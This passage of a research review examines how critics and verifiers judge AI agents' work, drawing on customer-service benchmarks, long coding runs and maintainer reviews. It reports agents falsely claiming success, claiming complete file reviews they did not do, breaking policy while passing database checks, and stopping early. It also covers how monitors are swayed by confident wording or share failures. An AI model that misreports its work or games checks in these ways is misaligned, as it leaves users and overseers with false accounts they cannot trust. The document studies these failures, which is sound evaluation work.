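| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures. False successes made up about 10% of all conversations in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom. Rates varied widely with the agent's model. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, even though it is a reasoning model. It often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

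The label relies on a confident phrase and a wrong database, which don't prove that the agent's statement was untrue. If an agent cancels a booking against company policy and then writes "your reservation has been cancelled", the statement is true even though the action was wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 tau2-bench conversations, and in 53 of them the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 13 of these, a required change was missing. In at least 36, the agent made a change that was unwarranted, wrong in its details or badly timed. Im's sample deliberately covers cases where automatic evaluators disagreed, so the proportions may not be typical. Still, a critic that only looks for a missing action would probably overlook many of Advani's false successes.

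False success can be labeled more clearly in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, because agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and tests then check the apps. Advani kept only the two types of agent that sometimes reported failure. These agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a status.

That share leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything. The same two types of agent produced 1,042 such runs, and if all of them failed, false successes were about 49% of failures. Success reports were still poor evidence, since about 71% of them were false. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

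### Why telecom might be different

In the telecom tasks, the agent helps a simulated customer fix their phone service, and the customer operates the phone. The customer can therefore see whether a fix worked, which may discourage or correct false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one such domain, which produced just 15 false successes. Troubleshooting also differs from refunds and bookings in other ways, and an agent may find it easier to recognise that a phone still has no signal than that it has booked the wrong fare.

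The phrase lists might also work better for refunds than for repairs, but that wouldn't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the figure for airline or retail. A better test would keep the airline tasks the same and let the simulated customer look up the booking.

### Five critics, and none above 0.65

Advani tested five models as critics on about 300 of the tau2-bench conversations. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for the likelihood that the attempt had failed. The main test, measured by AUROC, was whether false successes got higher scores than real ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

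The critics used five prompts. In three of them, they judged the whole conversation, the conversation without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool calls with their results. In the other two, they went through a checklist or examined the conversation turn by turn. Three of the models also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken.

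| AUROC | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65. The result with the task specification is the most surprising, because a critic with the list of correct actions mainly has to compare it with what the agent did. The results may be this low because the critics received too little information about what happened. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters for the classifiers described below, but it isn't clear whether the critics received the same shortened text.

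The question may also have caused some of the critics' errors. Advani asked whether the agent had completed the user's task, but in many airline tasks the correct outcome is to refuse the request. A critic without access to the policy could easily mark a correct refusal as a failure, which would lower its AUROC even if it detected some of the false successes.

### Confident language

Advani's explanation is that critics take a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 gave failed conversations a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent closed confidently than when it admitted failure. This alone doesn't show that the wording caused the difference, because an agent that admits failure may also have failed more visibly.

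A small experiment gives more direct evidence. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages as confident reports of success, leaving the actions unchanged. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of two critic models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 11 of 45 cases each.

The agent's confident language was probably not the critics' main difficulty, though. Removing the closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Some confident language may remain earlier in the conversation, but the critics also did poorly when they saw none of the agent's messages.

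Advani suggests that the critics in AppWorld, which were given only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, treated long sequences of calls as completed work. The evidence for this is weaker, because on easy tasks false successes had fewer calls than honest failures (23 compared with 37 on average), so a preference for long sequences would have helped the critics there.

The best AppWorld critic scored 0.54 at separating false successes from honest failures. This score is weak evidence of how well it detects failure, because both groups consist of failures. A perfect judge of completion would give both the same verdict and score about 0.5.

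### A classifier that counts words

Advani compared the critics with much simpler programs. One learns from labelled examples to estimate whether a conversation is a false success. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to rarer ones, and feeds the results into a series of decision trees. On tasks that were not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about 1 millisecond per conversation, while a critic call takes about 4 seconds.

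Part of the classifier's advantage comes from how the labels are defined. By definition, no false success ends with "I cannot" or a similar phrase, but many real successes do, because the agent was right to refuse. The classifier can learn this pattern from examples, while a critic has to determine whether the refusal was correct. "I cannot" and "to a human" were among the classifier's most useful features. Advani found that the classifier's score hardly fell when the 30 most useful features were removed, but related words could still provide the same information. A fairer test would use only conversations that end with a claim of success.

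The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95 at identifying which failed runs had reported success, but this has little practical use because the status field already shows it. A developer needs to know whether a reported success is real, and this test did not measure that.

Advani also considered a company that can review only 10% of its conversations. Reviewers would find 72% of the false successes if the classifier chose the conversations, compared with 13% if the best critic did. These figures are not directly comparable, because the classifier and the critic were tested on different mixes of conversations. Based on the published precision and recall, about 7% of the classifier's conversations were false successes, compared with about 45% of the critic's. At 45%, even a perfect critic could find only 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the conversations.

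The classifier still performs much better than the critic relative to how common false successes were in each test set. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false successes, about seven times the rate in its test set. For the critic, the figure was 58%, only 1.3 times the rate in its test set.

Because some false alarms remain, a person has to review what the classifier flags. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the business it was trained on. When Advani trained a simple version on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.83. A company can run such a classifier cheaply, but only after someone has established which past conversations really succeeded.

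### A newer critic, with and without the policy

Four of Advani's five critics date from 2024 or early 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best. Im tested critics including a more recent model, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, on 120 labelled conversations. The agents in those conversations were GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Im also tested a rule that calls no model and checks only whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

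The error rates below are calculated from Im's estimates. The last column counts the 11 cases in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade.

| | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Forbidden changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |
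| Change-or-no-change rule | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
| Benchmark's database check | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better critic than the older models, so Advani's ceiling of 0.65 may not apply to it. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Im's failures include honest ones, which are easier to recognise. But the newer model still accepted almost a third of the failures, and its overall agreement with people was no better than that of the simple rule. The rule takes little compute, but someone has to specify for each type of request whether the database should change. It also fails to catch changes that have the wrong details.

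Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the company policy made it reject nearly every conversation, including 40 of the 55 that people considered correct in every respect. Some of these 40 rejections may reflect a stricter standard, because the two annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent later corrected. The annotators also found the policy hard to apply, and their agreement on compliance had a kappa of only 0.31 even after they discussed the criteria. One annotator was Im and the other was a colleague, so their labels are less independent than an outside team's would be.

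A small critic can do better when the procedure is simple. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with a short written procedure and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply was the same as in the correct run. A 14-billion-parameter critic that read only the request and the reply flagged these 200 no more often than the correct runs they came from. When given every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs.

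But the critic rarely checked the agent's reply to the customer. In other runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The critic caught one of these promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. So even a critic that follows the agent's actions closely may miss a false statement to the customer.

### Would access to the database help?

None of these critics could query the database, but access wouldn't solve their main difficulty, which is determining which change was correct. The database doesn't contain that answer, and the conversation log already records each change the agent made and whether the system accepted it. *VeriCUA*, which reads stored data, rejected about 80% of false claims of completion, but on desktop tasks rather than in customer service.

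Shi and colleagues found that tools helped much less on database tasks than across all their tasks. On the database tasks, tools raised the F1 score by only 1.8 points for GPT-5 mini, to 67%, and by 6.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. These tasks involved managing databases, not serving customers, but the results suggest that a critic with access to a database can still struggle to judge whether its contents are right.

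A critic also needs to receive the evidence that already exists. In another experiment, Im used GPT-4.1-mini as a critic to approve or reject each database change before the agent could make it. Without the critic, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding it did not significantly reduce that rate. In one retail conversation, the critic rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, but the software gave the critic only the first 800 characters.

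Some apparent errors by critics may be errors in the benchmark. Of the conversations in Im's sample that failed the database check, people judged about 24% to be successes. Sierra, which made the benchmark, has since corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29 of the 50 airline tasks changed in the next version, tau3-bench. If Advani's labels contain similar mistakes, some of the conversations counted as false successes were real successes, and the critics were right to accept them.

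Advani's study supports the conclusion that an agent's claim of success is weak evidence, and that a critic often accepts the claim when it has no reliable account of the correct outcome. This is narrower than the study's broad case against critics, because the study doesn't show that a newer critic with a clear procedure would do as badly.

### A correct database and a broken procedure

A database check can also pass an agent that treated the customer badly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied this on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They ran agents built on three models four times on each airline and retail task, then had a critic check the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes for procedures the agents had broken.

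The critic was GPT-5. It received the company policy, the benchmark's information about the correct outcome and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent had:

- followed the policy and described it correctly
- done what it said it had done
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions

A successful run with any violation of these requirements counted as a "corrupt success".

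| Success rate | Retail, benchmark | Retail, no violations | Airline, benchmark | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes involved a violation, depending on the agent and the domain. Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on the benchmark's retail tasks, but lower when violations counted against the agents.

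In one airline case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but transferred the customer to a human with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. In another case, the agent booked the right flight but told the customer that one leg left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

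### How far to trust the critic's accusations

To check the critic, Cao and colleagues took the cases where it had flagged an unnecessary or forbidden action and compared the agent's actions with the benchmark's list of expected actions. They found extra actions in about 90% of these cases, but this is a loose test because any extra action counted as confirmation. They also reviewed 150 other flags by hand and confirmed 89%. They then examined all 131 airline runs that the critic had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 (95%).

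These checks measure only the critic's precision. Cao and colleagues did not report a review of the runs it left unflagged, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. They also began each review from the violation the critic had flagged, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If the precision measured in the airline domain is accurate, correcting for false positives would lower Mistral's share of corrupt successes there only from 78% to about 74%, and counting any missed violations would raise it again.

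GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the fewest violations. Because models can judge their own work leniently, a critic from another model family should repeat the comparison. GPT-5 also had access to the benchmark's correct outcome, which a company monitoring live conversations would not have.

The headline figures measure how often agents broke any rule, however minor. One agent told a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be modified, without mentioning that the customer could still change cabin. This counts as much as offering compensation to someone who isn't entitled to it. A company that cared only about serious harm would count fewer violations.

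The same kind of problem appears in the newer benchmark, tau2-bench. Im, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the airline database broke the policy, even when the final state was correct. Their figure counts single calls rather than whole runs, so it can't confirm Cao and colleagues' percentages, but it does show that an agent can break the rules and still leave the database correct.

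The reviews also found faults in the benchmark. In one conversation, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered her a new booking. The message in which she accepted also ended the simulation, before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the database check would have failed the run, because the task's designers had expected only a refusal.

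*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, uses programs for exact checks and a language-model critic for requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether the agent gave a required disclosure. The critic works from a checklist for the task and must cite an event in the log for each finding. It fails the run if any item fails, even a minor one. The default critic is GPT-5.6 Sol, which rejected most of the correct conversations in Im's test when it had to apply the whole policy. A short checklist may make it less strict, but developers would need to test it on known successes as well as known failures to find out.

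## Long coding runs with a separate evaluator

Programmers have long checked their own work with hand-coded test suites, which are collections of unit tests like those the model wrote for itself in Reflexion. When an agent repairs an established project, a suite usually exists already. An agent that builds a new application over several hours starts without one, so its developers need another way to tell when the application is finished.

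### Agents that stopped too early

A large project doesn't fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, can split the project into sessions, but each session starts with no memory of the one before. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described how Claude Opus 4.5 handled requests such as building a clone of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to try to build everything at once and fill its context window halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features already existed and "declare the job done".

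Anthropic responded by having the first session list everything the finished application should do, which came to more than 200 features for the clone. Each entry gives the steps for testing a feature and has a `passes` field, which starts as false. To test the "New Chat" button, for example, the agent has to click it and check that a new conversation appears in the sidebar. According to JR Academy, a training provider, later sessions may change only the `passes` field, so an agent can't finish early by deleting requirements.

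Tests of individual functions can all pass while the application is unusable, for instance because a button isn't connected to its function. The agent therefore has to try each feature as a user would. ZenML, a software company that collects case studies, reports that the harness gave Claude tools such as Puppeteer, which lets a program operate a web browser.

The list replaces one vague question with about 200 specific ones, much as Voyager's curriculum set tasks that its critic could judge. But the agent that builds a feature also marks it as passed, so it can still stop too early if it judges its own work leniently. Anthropic's post describes better results but doesn't measure them or show how much the list or the browser contributed.

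Agents can also stop early for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up as it approached the apparent limit of its context window. Starting a fresh session with written notes solved this, and Opus 4.5 mostly did not have the problem. Other developers use the "Ralph Wiggum" method, in which a script keeps sending the agent back to work. This prevents early stopping but doesn't judge whether the work is correct, and the Reflexion experiments showed that an agent that keeps working without such a judgment can damage correct code.

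### A critic that uses the application

Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, gave the judging to a separate agent. When Claude evaluated its own work, it praised results that were clearly mediocre. A separate critic was also lenient at first, which fits Song's finding that a fresh session alone makes little difference. But making a separate critic sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

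The first trials were in web design, where no test suite can check whether a page looks good. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave the critic examples of scored pages. The critic opened each page in a browser, tried it out, scored it and wrote a critique. The design agent then revised the page. Each run had 5 to 15 of these rounds and took up to four hours.

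Scores generally rose during a run, but Rajasekaran often preferred a page from the middle to the last one. Even the first drafts, which no critic had seen, were better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the design agent what the critic would look for, as Huang and colleagues found when they moved missing requirements into the first prompt.

For whole applications, the harness used planner, builder and critic agents. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and the builder wrote the code one feature at a time. Before each feature, the builder and the critic agreed on a list of testable conditions. The list for one level editor had 27. The critic then operated the running application through Playwright, another tool for controlling browsers, and checked the interface, the server's responses and the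 database. It also scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the feature failed and the builder received a detailed critique.

The critic needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it found real faults but then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to prevent similar ones. The final critic therefore reflects one person's standards, and Rajasekaran reports no error rate for it.

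### What the critic caught, and what it missed

One request was for a program for making simple video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. Rajasekaran gave it to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. In the harness's version, the game worked. The critic had reported faults such as these along the way:

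| Condition | What the critic found | Cause it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with tiles | Tiles appear only where the drag starts and ends | The function for filling rectangles exists, but releasing the mouse doesn't trigger it properly |
| The user can delete a character's starting point | The Delete key does nothing | The code requires two selections, but a click makes only one |
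| The user can reorder the frames of an animation | The server returns an error | The server mistakes the word "reorder" for a frame number |

These critiques described what the builder should change, which is often unclear from a failed test. The finished program still had small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in features that the critic had not tested thoroughly. When Rajasekaran played the game, the character sank into a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

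The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200. This comparison doesn't show how much the critic alone contributed, because the planner had also turned the request into 16 features, many more than the single agent attempted, and the builder had far more time. To measure the critic's effect, Rajasekaran would have had to run the same planner and builder without it.

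A later run gives a better idea of the critic's cost. Rajasekaran used the newer Opus 4.6 to build a music production program, and the critic now examined the whole program after each round of building instead of one feature at a time.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 9 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
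| Second check | 7 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third check | 10 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The critic's three checks cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, but led to another $42.77 of building. Without the critic, the run would presumably have ended after the first build, at a total cost of about $72. The checks and repairs therefore increased both cost and time by about three quarters.

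That money paid for basic functions. After the first build, the user couldn't move clips of music along the timeline, and the program had no panels for playing instruments. After the second, the program again looked more complete than it was, because the recording button changed when the user pressed it but the program captured no sound.

Rajasekaran concludes that a critic is worth its cost only for tasks that the model can't do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 handled some tasks well without the critic that Opus 4.5 had needed, so checking those tasks became an unnecessary expense. The rule is sensible, but it rests on a few runs that one person judged.

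### Completion checks in other coding tools

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used a critic on a much larger scale. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of code for one project, which Fortune (2026) reports was a web browser. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Whether a browser is finished is a much vaguer question than whether a tool fills a rectangle, so a judge of such a project probably depends heavily on how well the planners have defined the tasks.

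Anthropic has also published sample code for long runs. SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents* describes the code's main rule as a "Default-FAIL" contract, under which a task counts as failed until observable evidence shows that the agent has completed it. Similarly, in VeriCUA an agent's claim does not count as proof.

Sometimes a trusted program can replace the critic, though few new applications have an existing equivalent to compare against. Anthropic had Claude write a Boltzmann solver, a program that models the early universe. A small numerical error in such a program can distort every later result. Claude compared its solver's output with that of an existing solver to find where the two diverged.

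Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reports that the company's long-running agents produced substantially larger pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Size is a poor measure of quality, however, because a pull request is useful only if the project's maintainers accept it.

### Code that passes the tests and is still unusable

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with human reviewers' judgments. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had written tests for each task, which the agent didn't see. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points.

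METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Four of the attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one had a fault in its core function that the original tests missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of them, about a third of the time the original developers took for a task. The estimates are rough, and mature projects like these have unusually strict standards.

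Test suites don't measure most of these faults. A test checks what a function returns, but maintainers also need code they can read, document and change later. If an agent duplicates an existing function, its code may return all the right values and still make the project harder to maintain.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used actual maintainers as reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source Python projects, with tests taken from the human repair. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

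The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had once accepted, and approved only 68%. To adjust for this strictness or inconsistency, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. After this adjustment, about half of the models' repairs that passed the tests would still not have been accepted. On average, the models scored 24 points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

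Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and judging by the published figures, the maintainers approved a little over a third of the repairs that had passed the tests. When METR used a looser standard and counted every repair that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

Some of the rejected repairs didn't solve the problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. With the later Claude models, more of the rejections were only about code quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* also reports METR's estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes of human work when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable,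 because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the human authors had usually revised their work after comments from reviewers, while each model had a single attempt. Feedback from a critic requesting documentation or simpler code might close part of the gap, but METR did not test this. The maintainers were more lenient than usual by ignoring missing tests.

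### Tests that reject working code

A test suite can also fail a correct solution. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and later audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

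In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of code must show the types a programmer has declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the benchmark's task description did not mention. For example, one developer fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy in a single change, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one. Both faults arise because developers write such tests to confirm a particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

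METR found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one of the problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, and the problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A solution rejected by a faulty test may also be wrong for other reasons. And because METR's sample covered only 27 problems, the true rate could be close to 20%.

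Faulty tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate at least 10 points must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little, so incomplete work passes.

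### Reading the code and running it

A critic can judge software by reading the source code or by running the program. Reading can reveal a duplicated function, or a mistake in a branch that no test reaches. But when the critic only reads, it has to predict what the code will do, and it may be wrong. Running the program shows what happens, but only for the inputs and clicks that the critic tries.

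Rajasekaran's critic used the program and read its code. It dragged the mouse to test the rectangle tool, saw that it failed, and then found the function that the mouse didn't trigger. From reading alone, it might have assumed that the function worked. Conversely, METR's maintainers found functional errors by reading repairs that had already passed the tests, which they couldn't run themselves.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro was a larger experiment in which agents both read and ran code, though they were judging the benchmark's tasks, not new software. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then inspected the project's files, ran tests and studied failed attempts at each task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing any of the automated analysis.

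The agents and the researcher classified 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classified 249. The agents fell furthest behind the engineers in finding tests that cover too little, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Like critics that accept incomplete work, the agents were worse at noticing what was missing. The audit doesn't show how much running the tests helped, because no agents worked from reading alone. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

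Wang and colleagues cite *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge et al., 2025), which compared critics that could read different amounts of the work. On 55 software development tasks, an agent that could inspect the intermediate products judged the work better than an ordinary model critic and as reliably as the human evaluation. This supports giving a critic access to the project's files, but the experiment didn't compare reading the files with running the software.

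A critic with access may not use it fully. Wang and colleagues also cite *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), in which 68% of runs had coding agents skip files they had been told to review. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. So in about 54% of all runs, a user who relied on the agent's report would have overestimated how much code it had read. The harness can record which files a critic opens, so a developer can compare that record with the critic's account.

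### When the agent and the critic share an error

A critic is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Wang and colleagues express the chance that two checks both miss a fault as the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first has. Suppose each check misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the second check misses 80% of the faults that the first missed, 16% get past both, so the second check hardly helps.

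A second model therefore helps only as far as its errors differ from the agent's. Even a very different model can fail if it relies on the same outdated source. Suppose an agent reads an old manual page and calls a function with arguments that the current version no longer accepts. A critic model from another company that consults the same page will approve the code. Either model would expose the error by running the code against the installed version.

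Wang and colleagues' annotations show several ways a check can go wrong, although they don't measure how often agents and critics make the same error. In 44 of the 95 failed runs, a check reached the wrong conclusion. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs and an invented fact in another 16. In 6 runs, the task description became garbled as one agent passed it to another, so a critic could carefully check an answer to the wrong question.

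They also cite a measurement from outside programming, Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), in which several AI monitors decided whether to approve payments. Every method that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. Adding a source of evidence that the agent has not used may therefore help more than adding another critic.

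In Rajasekaran's harness, the planner, builder and critic were all Claude, and all relied on the planner's specification. Rajasekaran had the planner leave out detailed technical instructions because an error in them would have carried over into everything the builder did. All three still shared some weaknesses. Both versions of the game-making program lacked an instruction to create characters before filling a level, and the critic never got this fixed. Since Claude can't hear, neither the builder nor the critic could tell whether the music program's songs sounded good.

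## What checking costs, and what retries do to errors

In Rajasekaran's music program, the critic's checks cost $10 and the rebuilding that followed them cost $43. A critic therefore adds more to the bill than the tokens it reads and writes, because its rejections lead to further attempts. It also adds the time everyone waits for its verdict.

### Where the money and time go

Providers charge for each token a model reads and usually several times as much for each token it writes. A critic mostly reads, and its verdict and critique may fill only a paragraph, though any reasoning before the verdict also counts as output.

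A critic that judges a finished run reads the trajectory once, while the agent rereads the history so far with each call to its model. Suppose a run has 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The agent reads 930,000 tokens and the critic reads 60,000, about 6% as many. If the critic checks every step with the full history, it reads as much as the agent does. Many providers discount text the model has just processed, which mostly benefits the agent and so makes a single check at the end more expensive relative to the run.

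Token use adds up in long runs. *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 4.17 million tokens for an agentic coding task, compared with about 3,400 for a chat about code. Screenshots also take many tokens, which is why VeriCUA used about nine times as many on recordings as on a live phone.

Waiting time matters when the agent or a customer can't continue without the verdict. A critic that scores yesterday's runs overnight delays nobody.

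### Why published overheads range from 3% to 53 times

The highest figures come from checking a single model output. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that verification could raise cost to as much as 53.2 times, and latency to as much as 28.9 times, that of producing the output unchecked. Several of their verifiers do far more than return a verdict. For example, one samples several new answers and takes the majority, and another has models debate before a judge decides. The baseline is one model call, so the added cost can still be small in absolute terms.

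In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), customer-service agents with checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline. A critic judges every action before the software executes it, and the agent can make up to three attempts at an action in each turn. The system also makes a planning call that the baseline doesn't, so the ratio overstates how many tokens the critic alone adds.

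A more selective check costs much less. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a critic to check calls that would change an airline's database before they run. The critic judges whether the change follows company policy, not whether the agent completed the task. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and critic, the cost of 200 conversations rose from $10.83 to $13.08, an increase of about 1.1 cents per conversation. The critic ran only 1.27 times per conversation on average.

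Time rose by a larger percentage than cost. The average conversation with GPT 5.4 went from 32 to 45 seconds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost rose by 7% and time by 66%. Part of the increase came from the critic's rejections, since the agent often had to ask the customer another question before trying again. On tasks that required a database change, GPT 5.4's conversations grew from 19 turns to about 23.

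At the low end, Zheng and colleagues report that verification took between 0.40% and 3.61% of run time, depending on the benchmark. Their critic reads only the request, the draft answer and a compressed summary of the evidence, then decides whether the draft covers the request and whether the evidence supports the draft.

| | What the critic checks | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ro and colleagues | one model output, sometimes by generating several more | one model call | up to 53.2 times the cost |
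| Sah and colleagues | every action, with added planning | a whole conversation | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens |
| Kang and colleagues | policy, before database changes | a whole conversation | 21% more money, 40% more time (GPT 5.4) |
| Zheng and colleagues | whether the answer is complete, from a summary | a whole run | at most 3.61% of run time |

The figures vary mostly because the studies divide by different baselines and run their critics more or less often. If a critic costs five times as much as one model call and runs once, it adds only about 10% to the cost of a run of 50 similar calls. The lowest figure also counts only the time spent verifying and excludes the extra rounds that follow a verdict of "incomplete".

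A critic can even shorten a run by stopping an agent that would otherwise continue. When Zheng and colleagues switched off the verifier along with other components of their system, the average run on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that combine several online services, rose from about 3.4 rounds to 7.4, and accuracy fell from about 94% to 61%. Because they switched off the components together, these changes can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

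### The retry model

A simple model shows how rejections affect cost and errors. Suppose the agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts. A critic with false rejection rate *r* and false acceptance rate *f* judges each attempt. The agent retries until the critic accepts an attempt, up to a total of *k* attempts.

The critic accepts a given attempt with probability

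*A* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

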